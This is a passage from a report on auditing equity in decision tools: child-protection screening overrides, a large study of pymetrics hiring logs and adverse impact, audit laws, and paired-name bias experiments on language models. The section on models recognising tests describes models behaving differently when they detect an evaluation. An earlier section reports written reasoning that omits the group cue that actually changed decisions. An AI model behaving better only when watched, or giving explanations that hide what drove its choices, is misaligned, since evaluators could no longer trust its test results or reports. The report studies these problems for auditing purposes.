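Across both groups, *c* was about 33% and *a* about 42%. If staff had overridden scores at these rates in each group, the 20-point gap would have fallen to about 5 points. It fell only to 9 points because the rates differed between the groups. A smaller gap does not show that the overrides were good. If staff had decided every case by tossing a coin, *c* and *a* would both have been 50% and the gap would have disappeared, but the decisions would have been neither fair nor safe.

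The difference in override rates does not prove discrimination either. Among children with scores of 15 or more, Black children tended to have higher scores, with 52% above the mandatory cutoff compared with 44% of white children. The analysis also uses corrected scores, which screeners did not always see, so in some apparent overrides the screener may have followed a wrong score shown on the screen.

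### How screeners explained their decisions

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine Allegheny call screeners and four supervisors. Most said they weighed the score against everything else in the report. One screener wanted to close a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Another recommended investigating a family with a score of 11 because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, past truancy and untreated dental problems.

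Nine of the 13 workers thought the tool overestimated risk for families with long public records and underestimated it for families without them. One screener pointed out that people with private insurance "go to private therapists", so the county has no record of their treatment. Workers who correct for this could reduce the racial gap without considering race, because Black families tend to have more contact with public agencies. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

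Five other screeners said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported or in the county's records. One said that many reports about Black families were "bogus".

These accounts don't fully explain the numbers. If staff often discounted high scores caused by long public records, one would expect them to close a larger share of high-scoring Black children's reports, but they closed a smaller share. The interviews also took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers showed staff the figures on racial gaps before asking about them, which may have prompted some of the explanations.

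The interviews are better evidence of what staff were trying to judge. The tool's designers focused on long-term risk, but screeners asked whether there was food in the fridge or whether a caregiver was on drugs. Several did not think a child's chance of removal within two years was relevant to their decision. One noted that the agency's involvement raises that chance, because "we're the only ones that can remove the children". As in Douglas County, some did not know what to do with a middling score.

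### What an audit should record

An agency can change a tool's effect on equity by changing its override rules, even if the model stays the same. Suppose Allegheny staff close a third of mandatory reports in each racial group without investigating them, and the county then bans these overrides. Based on the share of each group's reports that were mandatory in the corrected data, the investigation rate would rise by about 10.8 percentage points for Black children and 6.9 points for white children. If nothing else changed, the gap between the two rates would widen from 7.1 points to about 11.

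A stricter default can also make decisions more equal among children with the same score, as Allegheny's apparently did at high scores. The overall gap between groups can still widen if one group has more high scores. An auditor should therefore report the gap both overall and at each score.

The written rules are a poor guide to what staff do. On an earlier page, Allegheny County DHS told the public that calls with the highest scores "must be investigated". But in the fault study, staff closed about a third of the reports that carried the mandatory label without investigating them.

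For each decision, an agency should record the person's group and:

- the score, label and default on the screen at the time, since a later recalculation may differ
- whether staff opened the score, and when
- what they planned to do before seeing it, and what they finally did
- who approved any override, and the reason

Auditors need to know what a team planned before it saw the score, because a team can agree with a score without being influenced by it. In Douglas County, teams often agreed with a score after making up their minds. If the log contained only the score and the final decision, an auditor would count those cases as following the tool. Similarly, a team that had already chosen to investigate and then ignored a low score overrode the tool, but the tool did not change what happened to the family.

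With these records, an auditor can compare how often staff saw, followed and overrode the same score for different groups. Kentucky's judges, for example, departed from lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black. The reasons for overrides can help explain such differences. If supervisors often close high-scoring reports about white families because a relative is helping, the auditor can check whether they accept the same reason for Black families. Allegheny's early rules already required supervisors to document why they closed a mandatory report.

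## Decision logs from hiring software and the audits the law requires

Employers who screen job applicants with software have part of the record that child protection agencies often lack. The software stores a recommendation for every applicant, and many applicants state their race and sex. In 2026, researchers used one vendor's records to find disparities that its published audits had not shown.

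### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made between December 2018 and December 2022. The company pymetrics screened all of them, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion.

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. It does not use names, CVs or race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before an employer uses it.

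On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat these people as rejected, because the average position received 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at anyone the software had not recommended.

### The four-fifths rule

In US employment practice, a selection method has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest rate for any group. Suppose a tool recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the tool has an adverse impact on Black applicants.

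Bommasani and colleagues counted a position only if the difference was also statistically significant. In this example the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which is enough. With the same rates but only 40 white and 20 Black applicants, it would be 1.1 standard errors, and the position would not count.

Because the rule uses a ratio, it can pass a larger gap in selection rates and fail a smaller one. Selection rates of 95% and 80% give a ratio of 0.84, which passes, although the tool rejects the second group four times as often. Rates of 20% and 15% give a ratio of 0.75, which fails. A failure can start an investigation, but it does not prove illegal discrimination. During the investigation, the employer may be able to show that the test measures something the job requires.

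### How pooling hides disparities

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, so the combined figures pass. But people apply for particular jobs, and US guidelines call for assessing each job separately.

An invented example with two jobs shows how much the combined figures can hide.

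| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 160 of 200 (80%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 240 of 600 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 400 of 800 (50%) | 420 of 800 (52.5%) | 1.05 |

The tool fails the rule for each job, and both gaps are statistically significant. Yet Black applicants have the higher recommendation rate overall, because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where the tool recommends most people. Pooling jobs can also hide disparities that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

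When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found many failures.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% (39,986) | 14.7% (115,317) |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% (36,921) | 18.5% (105,118) |
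| Additional recommendations if the group had matched the highest group's rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Only 6 positions had an adverse impact on Hispanic applicants and 4 on white applicants.

These percentages are easy to confuse. The 10.6% is a share of only those positions where enough applicants had stated their race, but the Fortune article *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented it as a share of all the jobs in the data. The 82 failing positions are 4.7% of all 1,746, but nobody knows how many of the untested positions would have failed. Stanford HAI's summary, written by the researchers, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, although it is a share of their applications. The share of applicants is higher because someone who applies for several jobs is more likely to encounter a failing one.

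The failing positions also received more applications from Black applicants, an average of about 490, compared with fewer than 170 for the other tested positions. This pattern is partly statistical, because a gap is easier to detect in a larger group. If a position recommended 58% of 1,000 white applicants and 46% of its Black applicants, the difference would become statistically significant only with about 70 or more Black applicants.

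In the 82 failing positions, the recommendation rate for Black applicants averaged 29 percentage points below the highest group's rate, weighted by applications. Closing those gaps would have raised the overall rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the rate for white applicants. The modest overall gap therefore came from severe disparities in a minority of positions, averaged with the results from the rest.

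### How reliable the count is

Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will get some false alarms. The researchers used a standard correction meant to limit these to about 5% of the positions flagged, or about 4 of the 82. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions, or 17.6%. But they compared each group with whichever group had the highest rate in that position, and part of that group's lead may have been luck. The significance test does not account for this, so false alarms may make up more than 5% of the flagged positions.

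Race is unknown for 60% of applicants, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they missed other affected people and failing positions. The measured ratios could also be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

Many applicants were outside the United States, and London was the most common city. The researchers applied the US standard to all positions, so the 82 failures are not a count of possible violations of US law.

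The researchers also don't know what caused the disparities. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed that behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game tests risk tolerance with balloons that can pop, and Bana noted that risk aversion looks different for someone at the poverty line. The employees whose gameplay trained the models were also probably not very diverse.

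Checks during development evidently did not prevent these results. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Real applicants can differ from the people in the training data, which may also be why Amsterdam's corrected welfare model became biased again in live use.

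### What the vendor's audits reported

The company's published audits used combined figures. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covered applications from 2022, the last year of the study. It reported an impact ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants, and the software passed. Staff at pymetrics had run the tests, and BABL AI, an auditing firm, checked their methods and results. The auditors said they were not certifying the model as "bias-free".

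A later audit, reproduced in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, covered applications from 2024. Black applicants now had the highest recommendation rate of the main racial groups, at 59%, and the company said the results "indicate that our assessments are fair". The models may have improved, but only figures for each position could confirm that. In the invented example above, Black applicants also had the highest overall rate even though both jobs failed.

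Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the study, according to Lichtenberg. The company had voluntarily given the researchers the data and could not veto their findings.

### Rejection from every job

If many employers use the same vendor, the same person may be rejected repeatedly. pymetrics stores an applicant's gameplay and reuses it for up to 330 days, so one bad session can count against every application in that time. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models used by more than one employer, and 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model. Someone who applied to both employers in a pair could get the same score twice.

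Few people had applied to different employers with the same model, so the researchers studied a broader group, everyone who had applied to several positions screened by pymetrics. They measured how often the software recommended a person for none of them, which they call systemic rejection. To compare this with chance, they calculated how often it would happen if the decisions were independent:

Chance of rejection from all k positions = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

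Here s₁ is the share of applicants recommended for the first position, s₂ the share for the second, and so on. The researchers averaged the result over the sets of positions that people had applied to.

Systemic rejection, meaning rejection from every position a person applied to, was more common than expected by chance, however many applications people had made. It happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. For a rough comparison, the figures would be 6% and 0.1% if every position independently rejected half its applicants.

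These percentages describe few people, because 84% of applicants applied only once. About 35,700 people applied to exactly four positions, so around 3,600 of them were rejected from all four. Only 522 applied to exactly ten, and 4% of them is about 20 people. The study also counts positions rather than employers, so some of a person's applications may have gone to the same employer.

An excess over chance does not by itself show that the shared vendor caused the repeated rejections. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and have a 20% chance of rejection from any job, while the other half are weak and have an 80% chance. The average rejection rate is 50%, but about 21% of applicants would be rejected from all four jobs they applied to, even if four unconnected recruiters made the decisions.

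The researchers respond mainly with a comparison to an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In those data, the rate of rejection from every job was close to chance. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, so few repeated rejections could come from differences between strong and weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues also had to treat different CVs as the same applicant if they matched on characteristics such as name, race and age group. The experiment therefore cannot show how often several human recruiters would reject the same real person.

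A simulation gives better evidence about whether rejected people had applied for the wrong jobs. The software always gives the same answer for the same gameplay, so pymetrics could run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and return results for 939 of them. Each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. The researchers then assumed that people would apply only to positions connected to their real choices through other applicants. Under that assumption, a person would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

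*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that when firms share an algorithm, rejection by one need not mean rejection by all. If several firms hire in turn from the same ranking, the first takes the top candidate and the second takes the best of those remaining, so someone the first firm rejected can still get a job. This argument applies less well to pymetrics, whose models use a fixed cutoff of 0.5. Someone who scores 0.45 on a shared model stays below the cutoff even after higher-scoring candidates have found work, and can be hired only if an employer decides to look further down the list.

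### What the logs leave out

The records show the software's recommendations but not whom recruiters interviewed or hired. Some employers also divided the scores into three or five tiers instead of using a single cutoff. An employer that sometimes interviewed applicants the software had not recommended would have rejected fewer of them than the study assumes.

The records also don't show who would have done the job well, because employers can measure the performance only of people they hire. This is the selective labels problem again. The training data don't fill the gap, because a model that selects applicants who play the games like current staff is predicting a proxy outcome. If the games measure skills that matter in a job, some of the disparity may reflect differences in those skills, but if they don't, the employer is turning away good workers for no benefit. Bommasani and colleagues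 could not tell whether the games measure such skills, and say that this uncertainty affects their conclusions about repeated rejection but not their finding of adverse impact.

Smith reports that Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the software and see how they fare. Suppose 1,000 of a position's 2,400 applicants have no recommendation. The employer could pick 100 of them at random and send them to recruiters with the recommended candidates, without showing anyone the scores. If recruiters hired them about as often as the recommended candidates and they performed as well, the software would be adding little. The employer would need to repeat this for many positions, since only a few of the 100 would get jobs and fewer still would belong to any one minority group.

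The logs also contain no decisions made without the software, so they cannot show whether it made hiring more or less equal. Without it, recruiters might have sorted applicants by university or past employer. The 10.6% for pymetrics is not comparable with the 7% of positions in which Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names. Their experiment changed the names on otherwise similar CVs, while the pymetrics figures compare real applicants who may differ in many ways. A randomised trial comparing the software with the employer's previous screening process would better measure its effect on equality in hiring.

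### What the law asks for

New York City has the most specific audit law. Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, a summary of the results is public, and candidates have received notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out these requirements in its final rule (DCWP, 2023) and began enforcing the law in July 2023. The audit must cover race and sex, but not age or disability.

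The law does not set a minimum impact ratio. BABL AI's criteria required only that the vendor explain any ratio below 0.8. City guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all the positions. An employer could then publish a passing result even if the tool fails for the jobs that employer is advertising. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position. They also cite research showing that employers have wide discretion to decide that the law does not apply to them, in which case they publish nothing.

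An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, including in recruitment. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for such decisions. The prohibition gives them a reason to test their tools, but Illinois does not require a bias audit, and the law sets out no testing procedure.

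The European Union's AI Act classes most systems that filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk. Developers must examine the training data for possible bias and design the systems to record logs automatically. Employers must assign people to oversee the systems and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The version adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for hiring systems until December 2027 at the latest, so employers should check the amended text for the current date.

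Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group without a good job-related reason, even if nobody intended it. The law has not changed, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate impact provisions still protect workers from unfair AI screening and are among the few tools available until Congress passes new laws. Burrows, a critic of the order, formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII.

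An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. But to show adverse impact they need the recommendation rates for the job they applied for, and usually only the employer and its vendor have those records.

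## Experiments that change only a person's group in prompts to language models

In a paired-prompt test, a researcher gives a language model the same case twice and changes only the person's apparent group. This avoids the differences between real applicants that complicate the analysis of hiring logs. The test requires no records from an employer or vendor, so anyone with access to a model can run one.

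### From fictitious CVs to prompts

The method comes from field experiments in labour economics. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs under different names. CVs with white-sounding names received more callbacks than equivalent ones with Black-sounding names. An employer would notice two copies of the same CV, but researchers can give a language model the same document under both names in separate requests, with no memory of the first carried into the second.

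A basic test has four steps:

1. Collect a set of cases, such as CVs or loan applications.
2. Write two versions of each that differ only in a name, a pronoun or a stated group.
3. Send every version in its own request and record the output, which may be a score, a yes or no, or a piece of text.
4. Subtract one output from the other within each pair, and average the differences.

If dᵢ is the difference for pair *i*, *n* is the number of pairs and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, then:

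Estimated effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n, with standard error s/√n

Suppose a model decides whether to interview candidates based on 1,000 CVs, each submitted once with a Black-sounding name and once with a white-sounding name. It accepts both versions of 480 CVs, rejects both versions of 440, accepts only the Black-named version of 50, and accepts only the white-named version of 30. The interview rates are 53% for Black-sounding names and 51% for white-sounding names, a gap of 2 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is 0.9 points, because only the 80 CVs with different decisions add noise. If each group had 1,000 separate CVs instead, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

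Researchers often reuse a few CVs with many names, which makes the formula overstate how much they have learned. For example, 12 CVs under 40 names make 480 prompts that describe only 12 careers.

### Early tests disagreed about the direction of bias

In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues varied people's demographic details across dozens of written scenarios, including hiring and credit decisions. The model favoured women and minorities, but adding a sentence that asked it to disregard such characteristics largely removed this favouritism. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) also found favouritism towards women and minorities in hiring. However, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, a November 2026 audit, cites earlier experiments that found the reverse. In one, which used 42 prompt templates, models gave the least advantageous advice about people with names associated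 with Black women. In another, models' hiring emails favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones, though the pattern depended on the prompt.

Hofmann and colleagues (2024) changed the person's dialect instead of their name. Models made racist decisions about people based on dialect alone, but responded more favorably when the prompt stated the person's race. A model could therefore pass a test that states race explicitly and still treat people differently because of how they write.

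Differences between old and new models, or between hiring and other decisions, don't fully explain the conflicting results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that the earlier studies differ in models, documents, cues and outcomes all at once. In a single study, Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured some groups when comparing candidates for a job but penalised them when setting one person's salary.

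Counting how many studies found bias doesn't resolve this. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 93.7% of 16 studies found gender bias. Readers can infer little from that share about how large the bias was, or about whether it persists in current models, since the studies included older models such as BERT and GPT-3.5. Researchers may also be more likely to publish results that show bias.

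### Bias that appeared in realistic hiring prompts

A test can miss bias because its prompts are too simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first used short prompts that asked a model to screen candidates and warned it against discrimination. The gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. Their documents included 111 real CVs from information technology.

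| Prompt, always with a warning against bias | Models | Gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | Four open models | Under 2 points |
| Meta's company details added | Mistral Small 24B | 11 points in favour of Black candidates |
| Meta's details, yes-or-no answer | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points in favour of Black candidates |
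| Meta's details, written reasoning before the answer | The same three | No measurable gap |
| Meta's details, written reasoning, only the top 10% accepted | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The gap in favour of Black candidates returned |

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page had caused the bias, but deleting those phrases left it at a similar size. The warnings may have contributed, since every prompt in these comparisons contained one.

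Part of the change may also come from how the researchers measured the gap. A name can change a yes-or-no answer only for a candidate near the cutoff. Suppose a model's internal scores follow a bell curve and a Black-sounding name adds a tenth of a standard deviation. If the model accepts half of the candidates, the gap in interview rates will be about 4 points. If it accepts 2% or 98%, the gap will be about half a point, even though the name changes the score by the same amount. Adding company details could therefore reveal an existing preference just by moving more candidates close to the cutoff. An auditor should report acceptance rates alongside the gap and collect scores where possible.

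Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent group, and found no mention of race or gender in the model's written reasoning. An employer who reviews the explanations one at a time would probably miss the pattern, because each could sound reasonable on its own.

Removing names would not reliably solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni group, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but a correction that the researchers had derived from names in a separate set of prompts reduced this gap too, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

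The correction alters the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers average the activations for prompts about each group and find the direction, *u*, that separates the two averages. They then change each activation, *v*, as follows:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the groups. If prompts about white and Black candidates sit at 3 and 5 on this line, the edit moves both to 4. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting tested. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small) and 3.7 points (the smaller Gemma-3 model). Making the edit requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

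### Care records with the sex changed

Models also write summaries that people use to make decisions, and these can differ by a person's group even when they contain no explicit recommendation. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used 617 real descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers in a London borough. He made a male and a female version of each, then had four models summarise both versions at six lengths. Two of the models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma (7 billion), were recent at the time.

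| Terms in the summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma: physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Gemma: mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Gemma: "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| Gemma: "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| Llama 3: physical health | 13,696 | 13,618 |

Gemma described men's needs more directly. One summary described a man's treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the female version mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Invented diagnoses were very rare, so the difference arose mainly because the model left out details about women. Llama 3 showed no significant differences on any of the measures.

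The hiring tests found that models favoured women, but here the harm would fall on women, because a care manager who reads a vaguer summary may allocate less help. Rickman did not test whether this happens. An in-person assessment might correct the impression the summary gives, though he doubts it would do so fully.

In this study, Llama 3 cleaned the original notes and produced the versions with the sex changed, so it later summarised text it had partly written. This might have given it an advantage over Gemma. The tests on whole themes also treat each word as independent, although many summaries came from the same record, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The results for individual words are firmer, because they also had to hold in a regression that compared summaries of the same record.

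Rickman also found that a tool for measuring bias can itself be biased. One sentiment-scoring program gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original notes, before any model had summarised them, so he excluded it. The two programs he kept gave summaries positivity scores that were barely correlated (0.09), so the counts of specific words are more informative than the sentiment scores.

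### A large test of 2026 models

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five newer models. Three were commercial (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra), and two had downloadable weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage. For each area, the researchers combined 12 profiles with 40 names that signalled whether a person was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and male or female. They asked the models for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates.

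Vohra and Ravikiran tested an explanation for the conflicting results. In a study of charitable aid, Lukk (2026) had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. Of their 36 planned comparisons, about two would look significant by chance alone, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

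| Hiring, Black names compared with white names | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Chance of being shortlisted | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Rank among four candidates, larger follow-up sample | +0.008 places | −0.044 to 0.060 |

The rating difference is equivalent to giving one in every 21 Black candidates an extra point. It is about half the size of the difference Lukk reported and may be a small real advantage. The shortlisting result makes a large gap unlikely in these prompts. The ranking results are less informative outside hiring, where the test could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the aid study.

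The researchers checked their method by adding known disparities to the triage rankings. When they added a disparity of 0.50, they measured 0.48. They could not reliably distinguish added disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero, so the method could detect moderate bias but could miss small effects.

These results don't contradict those of Karvonen and Marks, who also found little bias with simple prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company details and turned off written reasoning where they could. Newer models may be fairer, but a proper test would use the same realistic prompts that produced gaps in 2025.

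A candidate's place in the list mattered at least as much as their name. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. In standard deviations, that is about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, though the difference could be due to chance. An employer that always lists candidates alphabetically could therefore disadvantage a group whose surnames tend to come late in the alphabet. Shuffling the list for each request would remove that risk.

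Rephrasing the instructions made little difference when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, with a gap of only 0.01 points. Black candidates had initially scored 0.32 points lower after the rephrasing, but the smaller sample for this test had given Black names weaker applications. Two paraphrases in one area can't show that wording never matters, and Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 15 points with some combinations of model, context and warning. Together, the studies suggest that the task and context in a prompt matter more than the exact phrasing.

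### Decisions under pressure

A model may give the same first answer for both groups but change it more easily for one of them. *FairStress*, released in October 2026 by the non-profit research institute Ai2, tests this with 300 scenarios in which a model chooses between two people. In some, one candidate is clearly stronger, and the test adds an argument for the other, such as a claim that a senior leader prefers them, to see whether the model changes its choice. Swapping the candidates' groups shows whether the same argument is more persuasive when it benefits one group.

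When prompts gave no information about groups, models treated equivalent scenarios almost identically. The models' behaviour became less symmetric as the prompts went from names to indirect cues and then to explicit labels. Ai2 also found that an argument's effect depended on which group it favoured, across models including Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen. If a manager can question a system's recommendation, testing only the first answer would miss this effect.

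The benchmark defines fairness as applying the same criteria to both groups and holding to a well-supported decision equally firmly whoever benefits. Ai2 acknowledges that someone who wanted to correct for past discrimination might choose a different standard. By that standard, a small preference for a disadvantaged candidate could be desirable, and some of the gaps in favour of Black candidates would not count as failures.

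### What developers publish

AI developers' own reports rely on different tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In one question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are at a book club, and the model must say who was forgetful. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds a sentence showing that the 22-year-old forgot some names, which makes the 22-year-old the correct answer.

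Mythos 5.1 answered all the ambiguous questions correctly, and 89.9% of those whose text supplied the answer. Its bias score on the second type was −0.91%, where zero means that errors lean neither towards stereotypes nor away from them. The negative score means that when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype, the model was slightly more likely to answer that it could not tell. In a case summary, such caution could leave out a true and relevant fact about someone's needs.

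The benchmark tests whether a model makes unsupported assumptions about people, but it provides little evidence of whether the model would shortlist people from different groups equally often. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for help with opposing views to measure political even-handedness, and Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%. But the card's tests of bias and integrity do not include decisions about applicants who differ only in race or sex.

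OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists one bias evaluation, which tests "first-person fairness", or how a chatbot treats the person using it. The risk is different when a recruiter asks a chatbot to judge someone else. A test of either risk cannot replace a test of the model on the specific decision that an employer or agency plans to have it make.

### What a name reveals

Names can suggest a person's social class, age or country of birth as well as race, so a gap in a model's responses to two sets of names may partly reflect those other traits. Applicants also choose what their names reveal. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which 19% of job applicants had changed their names, mainly because of concerns about discrimination.

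Using many names prevents one unusual name from determining the result. If individual names within a group typically differ by 0.1 rating points, comparing ten names with ten others gives a standard error of about 0.045 points from the choice of names alone, however many CVs the researchers use. With 100 names in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.014. Vohra and Ravikiran used ten names for each racial group and checked whether leaving out any one of them changed the results.

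Adding more names would not separate the effects of race and class if the Black names as a group suggested lower incomes than the white names. A researcher could choose names that people associate with similar incomes, or vary class separately through addresses and hobbies. Auditors need to separate the two effects if they want to attribute lost opportunities to race. If they only want to know whether applicants with these names lose opportunities, the whole effect matters, whatever the model infers from the names.

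Real documents make the test more relevant, but it is harder to change only the person's group in them. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the pronouns would not have produced a comparable case. He also excluded long records. The remaining cases therefore do not represent everything a social worker handles, and they omit some situations in which bias might matter most.

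*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) instead builds fictitious candidates around real jobs. It creates four pairs of Black and white candidates for each of 6,006 job postings, with schools and past employers suited to the area and industry. The resulting 24,024 pairs cover far more kinds of work than 12 reused profiles. The postings also provide the job descriptions that most of Karvonen and Marks's prompts lacked.

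### When the model recognises the test

Current models usually recognize two identical CVs under different names as an experiment. When Vohra and Ravikiran placed four identical applications side by side, models said in 89% of cases that the request was a test of fairness or bias, without being offered that answer. The models also ranked all four candidates equally every time. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. The instructions allowed ties, which are the natural answer for identical applications.

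To disguise the test, the researchers gave the four candidates different qualifications and rotated the names. The strongest profile might have an Asian name and the weakest a white name in one prompt, and the reverse in another. Across all the prompts, each racial group had equally strong profiles and appeared equally often in each position, so the comparison is fair on average, although no single prompt contains two candidates who differ only in name.

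Only 2% of answers then described the request as a fairness test. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the figure rose to 70%, but it was 74% for similar prompts with no racial contrast. The list had apparently suggested the answer, so researchers who ask a model whether it detected a test also need to ask about prompts without the contrast being tested.

A model might behave better when it detects a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra show. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked signs of test awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts. That audit looked for misbehaviour other than bias, so the figure does not show how often test awareness would affect a bias test.

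An organisation can largely avoid the problem by running the test inside the system it uses. It could copy a random sample of real cases, change the person's apparent group in each copy, and send the copies through the same prompts at different times. Staff would act only on the answers to the original cases. No single request would look unusual, and the prompts would be as realistic as possible. The organisation would have to protect the personal data and check that each altered copy still made sense.

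### Identical files and unequal lives

Even a perfect paired-prompt test shows only whether a model's output changes when the person's group changes and the rest of the file stays the same. The hospital score that predicted cost would have passed because it did not use race. Its bias came from the spending records, which the test would have held constant.

A language model that reads case files could disadvantage a group even if changing the name in a file doesn't change the model's output. If one group has longer police records for the same conduct, a model that penalises every long record equally will still penalise that group more. The name-change test also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that gave every applicant the same score would pass it.

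A failed test also does not directly measure harm. A 9-point gap in a model's interview recommendations might not carry over to actual interviews if recruiters ignored the model, or might grow if they followed it mainly when it agreed with their own preferences.

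## Measuring equity in general-purpose AI systems in use

An auditor can learn whether a model's unequal answers lead to unequal harm only by finding out what happened to the people who received them. This was possible in the Colorado trial because the county knew which children its teams had discussed, controlled which scores the teams saw, and could link the children to hospital records. People use a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot built on a language model, for many kinds of decisions, and the company that runs it has little of this information.

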